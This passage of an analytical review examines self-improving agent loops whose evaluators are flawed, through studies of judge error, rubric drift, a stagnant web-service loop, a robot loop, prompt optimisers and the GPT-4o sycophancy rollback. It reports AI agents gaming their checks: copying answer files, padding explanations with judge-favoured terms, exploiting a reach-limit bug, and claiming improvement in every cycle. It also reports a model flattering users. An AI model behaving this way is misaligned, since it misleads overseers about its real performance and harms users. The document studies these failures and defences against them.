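So when J is positive, the curator retires a skill if a is at most (0.45 − FP)/J. The table gives this threshold for several judges.

| Judge's errors | J | Skills that the curator retires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Those that succeed 45% of the time or less |
| 20% of verdicts wrong in each direction | 0.6 | 42% or less |
| 40% of verdicts wrong in each direction | 0.2 | 25% or less |
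| Passes 20% of failures | 0.8 | 31% or less |
| Passes 45% of failures | 0.55 | Only those that never succeed |
| Passes 70% of failures | 0.3 | None |
| Passes 1% of failures, fails 95% of successes | 0.04 | All |

False passes inflate every skill's measured pass rate, especially for the worst skills. If the evaluator passes more than 45% of failures, even a skill that never works stays above the retirement threshold. More trials don't help, because they only make the estimate of the inflated rate more precise.

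The formula from Zhang, Cui and colleagues implies that symmetric errors can cause the same cliff. When 45% of verdicts are wrong in each direction, FP is 0.45 and retirement breaks down at the same point. This contradicts their claim that symmetric errors cause graceful degradation at any rate below 50%. They tested symmetric errors only up to 40%.

The curator can fail with a judge that would be good enough for weight training. A judge that passes every success and half of all failures has a J of 0.5. If its errors were random, a model could still learn from it under GRPO, which compares answers with one another. The curator instead compares each skill with a fixed standard, and every skill meets that standard with this judge.

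Zhang, Cui and colleagues recommend changing the retirement threshold, but if the error rates are known, the curator could also correct the pass rate by subtracting FP and dividing by J, much as Wang and colleagues corrected rewards. Suppose all successes and 45% of failures pass, and a skill truly succeeds 20% of the time. It passes 56% of its trials, and the correction gives (0.56 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.2, so the curator would retire it. The corrected estimate is noisier than the original, so it needs more trials.

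### Retirement stopped, but performance barely changed

To test the theory, Zhang, Cui and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write sections of research reports from fixed sets of evidence. A program checked each section for five faults, including citations to sources outside the evidence and numbers without a source. The researchers treated the program's verdicts as correct, altered some before passing them to the loop, and used the unaltered verdicts to evaluate the agent. Each loop ran for 12 rounds, with three runs per setting.

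On the main set of 71 sections, the curator retired 1.3 skills per run with correct verdicts, 0.7 to 1.0 with symmetric errors, and 0 to 0.3 with false passes. These counts are too small to settle much, but the evidence is clearer on a harder set of 58 sections. There, the curator retired about seven skills per run with either correct verdicts or symmetric errors, but none when 45% of failures were marked as passes. When 70% were marked as passes, it also retired none or almost none on a set of 133 sections and on programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted.

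Someone monitoring the loop could easily miss the change. The loop kept evicting skills whenever the library was full, so total removals fell much less than retirements did.

The effect on the agent's work is far less certain. On the main set, performance was 2.1 points lower than with correct verdicts when the judge passed 20% of failures and 6.5 points lower at 45%, but 3.9 points higher at 70%. Zhang, Cui and colleagues conclude that a moderately lenient judge is the most dangerous. In their explanation, such a judge flags enough failures for the loop to keep writing skills but too few for it to retire the bad ones, whereas with a very lenient judge the loop also writes few new skills.

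Their figures give this explanation little support. The loop wrote 15.7 skills per run when 45% of failures passed and 15.0 when 70% did, a small difference compared with the 10-point change in performance. With only 28 test sections, the largest loss amounts to fewer than two sections. In a more sensitive comparison on the harder set, the researchers counted faults in sections that the agent wrote with different libraries. They found no detectable difference between the library built with correct verdicts and the one built when 45% of failures passed (p = 0.61).

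The library built with correct verdicts did not detectably improve the agent either. A gain of 12 points in one run shrank to 1.4 points over three runs. The experiment therefore shows that a lenient judge can stop skills from being retired, but not how much this would reduce the performance of an agent whose skills were useful.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 itself judged the sections, it was far too strict, passing only about 1% of faulty sections but failing about 95% of good ones. The curator then retired 10.3 skills per run, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues count as a sign that retirement still worked. But with those error rates, even a perfect skill would appear to pass only about 5% of the time, so the curator would retire any skill that reached 24 trials, good or bad.

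An audit can reveal such errors before the loop starts. The researchers inserted known faults into sound sections and checked which ones each evaluator caught. The program caught every fault of the five kinds it was written to find, but missed all the reversed claims, such as "growth" changed to "decline", and 95% of the altered numbers. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 92.7% of the reversed claims and 98.5% of the altered numbers. It also scored the sections with these faults lower than the originals for accuracy to their sources, which suggests that it wasn't just flagging nearly everything. However, it barely lowered its quality score for some faults the program always caught, so the two evaluators together cover more than either alone.

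Such an audit may not stay accurate. In these experiments, the researchers set the error rates, so no skill could affect them. With a real judge, the loop might write a skill that makes the agent's mistakes sound more convincing. The judge would then pass more of that skill's failures, which would protect the skill from retirement.

### A judge's usefulness depends on whether it can solve the task

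A judge without a reference answer may have to solve the task before it can grade an answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, analyse the simplest version of this idea, in which the judge works out its own answer and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It then accepts right answers at a rate of c. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's and spread evenly over the wrong answers, it accepts wrong answers at a rate of (1 − c)/(k − 1). Youden's index is therefore:

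J = c − (1 − c)/(k − 1) = (ck − 1)/(k − 1)

J is positive only if c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of random guessing. A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions has a J of about 0.47. If the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, J is lower, and it can be negative even when the judge does better than guessing.

To test the formula, the researchers used a loop that edits an agent's skill file. The loop decided which edits to keep by checking the agent's answers against known answers. Claude Sonnet also scored the agent's answers, but its scores did not affect those decisions. The researchers then calculated how often Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.5, and the highest possible score under the model is (1 + J)/2.

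| Task | Questions the judge solved | Upper limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free answers | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For mathematics and factual questions, the researchers compared only answers to the same question, because a judge that gives hard questions low scores can appear accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the factual questions, comparing answers across questions raised the measured value from 0.74 to 0.86. The science result has this weakness because the agent attempted each question only once, so answers could only be compared across questions. A second judge, Claude Haiku, scored 0.79 on the science questions, above the predicted limit of 0.69. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that the comparison across questions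 inflated its score, or that seeing the agent's reasoning helped it solve problems it could not solve alone.

Published benchmark scores can make a judge look better than it is. Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on the science questions when unfinished questions were excluded, but 62.6% when they were counted as wrong. It scored 54.7% on a newer set of similar questions, which it is less likely to have seen in training. The formula gives J values of 0.79, 0.50 and 0.40 for these scores, so the choice of accuracy figure can double the judge's apparent usefulness.

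The limit applies only when the judge has no reference except its own answer. Many tasks are easier to check than to solve, and a judge can also use outside evidence. For example, a judge of research reports can catch a reversed claim by comparing it with the cited source, without knowing the answer beforehand.

### Letting the judge decide

Chen, Wei and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which judges decided which edits to keep. They compared the judge-controlled loops with one that used the known answers and one that accepted edits at random. The table gives averages over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics. The number after each judge measures how well it scored right answers above wrong ones.

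| Task | What controlled the loop | Final score | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Known answers | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge (0.74) | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| | Judge (0.62) | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| | Random choice | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Judge (0.43) | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| | Random choice | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

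On mathematics, the loop with the judge finished about 11 points below the loop that chose at random, and both runs with the judge scored below both random runs. The theory predicts this for an evaluator that tends to prefer wrong answers, but the result is preliminary because each setting had only two runs.

On the factual questions, neither judge did better than random choice. The stronger judge avoided harmful edits but rejected many useful ones, and its final score was slightly below the weaker judge's. Its runs overlapped with the random ones, so its apparent disadvantage may be due to chance. Even selecting edits using known answers beat random choice by only 3.3 points on factual questions and 1.3 on mathematics, so a judge had little room to improve the results. A good judge could help more in an experiment with more harmful edits.

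### A rubric that falls behind the agent

Criteria that are useful at the start can become less useful as the agent changes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, tested this with RuHarness, a loop that uses a rubric, or list of criteria for good behaviour, to decide what to fix. In each round, the agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and a model turns recurring failures into criteria. The model then checks which attempts violated each criterion, without being told which attempts succeeded. The loop ranks the criteria by how closely violations match actual failures, among other measures, and uses the top ten to plan up to three edited versions of the agent. It tests these versions and the current agent on separate validation tasks, and replaces the current agent only if an edited version scores more than five points higher.

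The researchers removed or froze parts of this process but kept the validation test. The table shows average scores across five kinds of task with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Version | Practice tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Rubric updated every round | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| Updated rubric, all criteria instead of the top ten | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| No rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
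| Initial rubric kept throughout | 56.5% | 44.4% |

Without the rubric, the loop lost most of its gain but still improved the agent slightly. Freezing the initial rubric gave even lower averages than removing it, with almost no gain on new tasks. On those tasks, the agent scored 9.3 points higher with the updated rubric than with the frozen one, a difference that is unlikely to be only sampling error.

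The evidence that a frozen rubric is worse than none is much weaker. The difference is 0.6 points on practice tasks and 1.4 on new ones, while the standard error of each average on new tasks is nearly 3 points. The researchers repeated runs of the complete methods in two settings but reported no repeats of these reduced versions. The frozen rubric also beat no rubric on three of the five kinds of task, and its average was lower because it did badly on the other two. On new coding problems, it scored 57.0%, compared with 65.1% for both the starting agent and the loop without a rubric. On new office tasks, it scored 34.0%, compared with 40.0% for the starting agent and 44.0% for the loop without a rubric.

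The changes in the office-task rubric suggest why old criteria lose value. An early criterion required the agent to run its scripts instead of assuming they worked. Later criteria required it to check that the output file existed and had the right name, and then to check that reference files existed before reading them. A loop with only the early criterion would keep trying to fix a problem the agent had mostly overcome. On these tasks, the frozen rubric covered a shrinking share of the agent's failures over the rounds, while the updated one still covered most of them.

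Poor guidance alone does not explain how the agent could end up worse than it started, because the validation test should have rejected harmful edits. But the test was small enough that a harmful edit could easily have passed by chance, through the winner's curse. For coding, it had 54 tasks, and an edited version needed to solve only three more than the current agent to replace it.

### What to update and what to hold still

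The experiment tested the effect of freezing the criteria that guided new edits, but every version of the loop used fixed validation tasks and scoring rules to decide which edits to keep. The successful version updated its criteria, which supports updating how an agent's faults are diagnosed. The experiment gives no direct evidence for changing the test that an edited agent must pass.

A long-running loop may still need to replace its test once most candidates pass it, but old and new scores are then not comparable. Suppose the current agent scored 60 on the old test, and the new test adds five points to every agent's score. A candidate that is two points worse would score 63 and replace the current agent. A best-so-far rule that relies on a stored score, like the one in *Parthenon Law*, could accept a worse candidate in this way if the grading changed.

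Keeping the criteria fixed within each round and rescoring the current agent alongside the candidates avoids the problem. RuHarness already retests its current agent every round, so it could adopt new validation tasks between rounds without favouring the new candidates. Rescoring makes the comparison fair but does not ensure that the new criteria are good. An agent and its judge that change together can still settle on shared shortcuts.

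## Loops observed in long-running use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers kept a trusted score outside the loop, so they could see when the agent got worse. People who run a loop for real work may not have such a score, or may not act on it. Reports on a web service, a simulated robot, a set of legal and code-review prompts, and a ChatGPT update describe what happened over weeks or months.

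### Six weeks of accepted work and no new users

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a loop that a consumer web service ran for about six weeks. The loop judged its own work from the transcript of each cycle, and accepted any cycle that produced a new way of analysing the service's situation. It ran 61 cycles, evaluated 57 of them and accepted all 57. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search-engine indexing were zero or flat.

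The loop's own analyses described the stagnation, but these analyses also met the acceptance criterion, so the system kept working without improving. Park and Choi don't say when a person first noticed the stagnation, although the service's analytics contained evidence of it throughout.

The operators then added a separate program that read the outside measurements. It rejected a cycle if those measurements were zero and the cycle had no evidence of released work, such as a code commit or a live web page. In the next cycles, the loop switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This switch shows that the loop followed its acceptance rule, but not that the service did better, because a commit was enough to pass and Park and Choi report no rise in signups. The operators had also changed both the definition of progress and the source of the evidence at once. A new service may fail to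 attract users under any evaluator, so Park and Choi present the episode only as the motivation for a controlled test.

### A testbed that changes only the evaluator

In the test, an agent edited a small website to increase signups, and a simulator stood in for the users. The simulator checked whether the site had a clear signup prompt and measured the page size, the number of signup steps and the text length. It used these four features to calculate how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

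Every run used the same agent, tools and task. The evaluator was either the agent's own report, a stronger model that read the site's files and the proposed changes, or the simulator. If the evaluator rejected a change, the loop restored the previous version of the site. Park and Choi ran the loop three times with each evaluator, for six cycles per run, or 54 cycles in total. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

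| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 2.7 | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its reports could not be used to tell which changes had worked. In one run that relied on these reports, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles, then fell to 91 after the agent added a testimonial and other persuasive features that the simulator penalised. On average, runs that relied on the reports ended 19% below their peak but still at more than twice their starting level. This is graceful degradation over six cycles, though signups could have kept falling in a longer run.

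The stronger model accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that did harm, which gives a Youden's index of 0.225. This is weak evidence that it could distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

Park and Choi argue that this judge lacked information, not ability. To test this, they ran a second task three times with each of the same three evaluators. Success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the site's files, such as including an email field. In this task, the judge accepted only useful changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were useless. The result supports their argument, but checking five requirements is also easier than predicting how visitors will behave.

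The simulator-controlled runs ended with 92, 117 and 130 signups, so the weakest barely beat the self-reporting run that ended at 91. Part of their advantage could have come from feedback, because the agent also learned how many signups each change had gained or lost. Three further runs, in which the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted each change, still averaged 110 signups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting harmful changes.

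The size of the effect depends on the simulator, which Park and Choi built. If it had rewarded testimonials, both the agent and the judge would have looked better. They answer that real websites behave similarly, citing reports that about two-thirds of ideas experts find plausible do not improve results in experiments. Park and Choi also changed their main measure. The one they had registered counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that measure all three evaluators score 0%, because every unhelpful change the first two accepted did harm.

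Outside measurements can also have errors that an agent can exploit. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more signups and accepted the change. The stronger model rejected a similar change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real business might prefer that decision. The simulator also responded immediately and without noise, whereas real signups arrive late and vary by chance.

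### A robot that never completed its task

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge. In each round, the robot attempted its tasks, an agent proposed changes to its skills, and the loop kept the changes that passed tests in simulation. Agents could also ask for an external model, such as one for recognising objects, which a research agent would try to find and install. Only people could change the evaluators, the acceptance tests and the loop's memory.

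The loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed at the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts, so its success rate could not have fallen. On an easier task, putting an object in the sink, it succeeded 14 times in 230 attempts, 13 times before round 103 and once after. This could be a decline, but most of the successes were accidents in which a dropped object fell into the sink.

The fridge task was obviously failing from the start, but the reasons took much longer to find. One reason was that, for much of the run, the evaluator wrongly counted any target within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm as within reach. The agent learned to park the robot almost exactly at that limit. In 276 recorded successes the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, yet the arm could not complete the grasps that followed. The error was exploitable, like the trigger words in the weight-training experiments,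 although nobody had planted it. Another reason was that the description of the robot left out its torso lift, which it needed to reach the top shelf.

The acceptance tests were unreliable too. Between rounds 40 and 65, the loop accepted 22 changes that made no difference in new scenes. The old skills already succeeded in those scenes, so the test required no improvement there, and a change could pass just by fixing the recorded failure the agent had seen. Other errors came from noise. When Wang repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 of the differences did not recur.

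Unchanging observations also stopped progress. The simulator was deterministic, each task reused the same four starting scenes, and the loop kept running its best earlier programs. From round 90 to round 102, every attempt at the fridge task and a similar cabinet task ended as it had in the round before. The agents kept analysing failures they had already seen more than twenty times. A perfect evaluator would not have solved this, because the robot's attempts produced nothing new to evaluate.

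The loop's memory also discouraged agents from pursuing useful ideas. Agents could save a request for a new model in one of two places, but the loop treated requests in one of them as changes to the robot's code. It tested them, found that the robot behaved no differently, and recorded them as failed attempts. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of which concerned finding the right part of the fridge. The agent later declined to work on that problem 15 times because its records showed that it had already made the request. People fixed the fault only after round 102.

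Fixing it was not enough. The research agent then installed new models, but the robot's software never used any of the 11 that first appeared between rounds 114 and 121. The length of the task was a further obstacle, since the fridge task takes about fifteen steps and one failure usually ruins the attempt. If a change raises the success rate of one step by Δp, it raises the success rate of the whole task by

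(chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of completing the remaining steps)

From round 66 onwards, only 2.7% of fridge attempts got past the first four steps. Raising the success rate of the fifth step by 20 points would have raised overall success by at most 0.5 points, far too little to notice in four attempts per round. In round 118, the loop accepted a better grasping skill that had worked in new scenes, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded. A loop can thus improve one part of a system without improving the result its users care about.

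Wang's records show how the agents responded to each fault, but not how much progress each fault prevented, because there was only one run, during which Wang changed the underlying language model or its settings twice and people made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and other supporting software. The robot may also have lacked a necessary ability, since its vision models could find shelves but could not reliably tell which was the top one. A different kind of model identified the top shelf correctly in all four recorded images that Wang tried.

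### Prompts that learned to satisfy a faulty score

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of production loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. The loops used ten sets of 9 to 100 test cases each. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes: biased judges, faults in the scoring software, wrong reference answers, and reward hacking, in which the system raises its score without doing the task better.

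A judge's bias could make serious faults look harmless. One judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would eventually have run out of memory and crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded errors, which the judge called "defensive".

A scoring fault caused one loop to promote a broken prompt. The loop was trying to make a judge's ratings of code agree more closely with reference scores, and one edit replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the scoring software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the typical reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A person found the fault in an audit.

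Wrong reference answers made an agent worse at checking contracts even as its score rose. A data-processing bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Reward hacking mainly raised scores without improving the agents. Some agents copied the expected answers from files they found, scoring 100% on six sets of tests. Without access to the files, they scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, with 68.1% on the largest set, which had 47 contracts. In another loop, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge rewarded. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults.

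An error in one of the 47 contract cases exposed the copied answers. The case required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. An agent analyzing the case honestly would not do this, so one that passed must have seen the answer. Wahi does not report how long any of these failures went unnoticed.

### The checks that contained the failures

Wahi responded with a system called PROCTOR, which has five layers of protection.

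1. Agents take the tests in a closed environment without saved answers or file access.
2. The models that diagnose failures, propose edits and review them have no tools and keep no memory between iterations, so none of them can apply a change.
3. Fixed rules reject edits that are too large, tell the agent to use tools, or break the required output format.
4. The loop reserves some test cases and never shows them to the models that work on the prompt.
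5. The tests include deliberately impossible cases, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

A language model still reviews each edit, but it cannot overrule a rejection by the fixed rules. After applying an edit, the loop runs the tests again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty iterations. Six were edits that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three edits contained instructions to use tools, and two had too many examples. The other two were the broken rubric and the impossible case. The total overstates what the checks achieved, because Wahi reports that the loop had promoted the broken rubric and only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples were also within the limit in the optimiser's instructions, which was higher than the limit in the check.

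The language-model reviewer had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, so repeating the tests was the most useful protection. But repeating the tests helps only if the scores are right. If a wrong reference answer rewards the agent for ignoring tax law, deleting the tax rules raises the pass rate and the loop keeps the edit. The loop also keeps edits that leave the pass rate unchanged, so if the evaluator always gave the same score, every edit that passed the fixed rules and the reviewer would stay.

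Seven of the ten test sets were too small to have any reserved cases. On the largest set, one edit raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the reserved ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of general improvement, but the gain on the reserved cases was only two more passes out of 19.

Wahi also tried to fix the code-quality judge. Four rewrites of its instructions left its exact agreement with the reference scores at 42.6% to 46.3%, no better than the original. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi takes this as a reason to restrict what a judge can do instead of asking it to be careful. The gain was five of 54 code directories in a single run, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

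### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Human supervision does not always stop a model trained on a flawed reward from reaching users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

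OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from becoming too agreeable. User ratings are informative, but they sometimes favour agreeable answers, which makes their errors systematic. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

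The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured excessive agreeableness. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those to the existing model. This comparison was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

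OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model had kept working, but its behaviour had worsened in a way the company's tests did not measure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement from OpenAI, said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

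Reinforcement learning adjusted the model automatically, but the loop was not autonomous, because people chose the reward signals, combined the changes, interpreted the tests, and decided to release and then withdraw the update. An autonomous loop with the same rewards and tests would probably have accepted the model too, since the only evidence against it came from the testers' impressions. People could reverse the decision within days because they were watching how users responded and still had the previous version.

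### Failures that nobody reports

These cases cannot show how often loops fail. Operators discovered the failures because something outside the loop contradicted its scores, such as flat web traffic, an impossible test case or users' reactions. Some failures leave no such sign. In the Ratchet loop, for example, a lenient judge stopped bad skills from being retired but had no clear effect on the agent's work. Reports on evaluator failure also rarely cover loops that run without incident. Wahi warns against using the catalogue to estimate the relative frequency of the failures, since it contains only those that came up during other work.

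Selective reporting also makes failures seem easier to notice than they are. A fault detected after three days is more likely to be published than one detected after three years, and undetected faults are never published. OpenAI's quick discovery depended on a very large number of users, which most loops do not have.

Park and Choi recommend remedies they built themselves, and so does Wahi. Their knowledge of the systems helps them explain what went wrong, but they also have a reason to choose examples that their remedies handle well. Wang proposes twelve changes to the robotics loop and describes an experiment that could disprove nearly all of them, but did not test any. Outsiders can rerun Park and Choi's analysis because the testbed and its logs are public, but they can't examine the original web service. Wahi's systems are internal to a company.

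Only OpenAI, in its trial with users, ran a comparison alongside the system in real use. Wahi, for example, did not run the same prompts through a loop without the checks, so the 13 interventions do not show how much worse the prompts would have become. A direct test would start several copies of a loop from the same system, assign some of them the new evaluator at random, and have people who did not build it measure the results.
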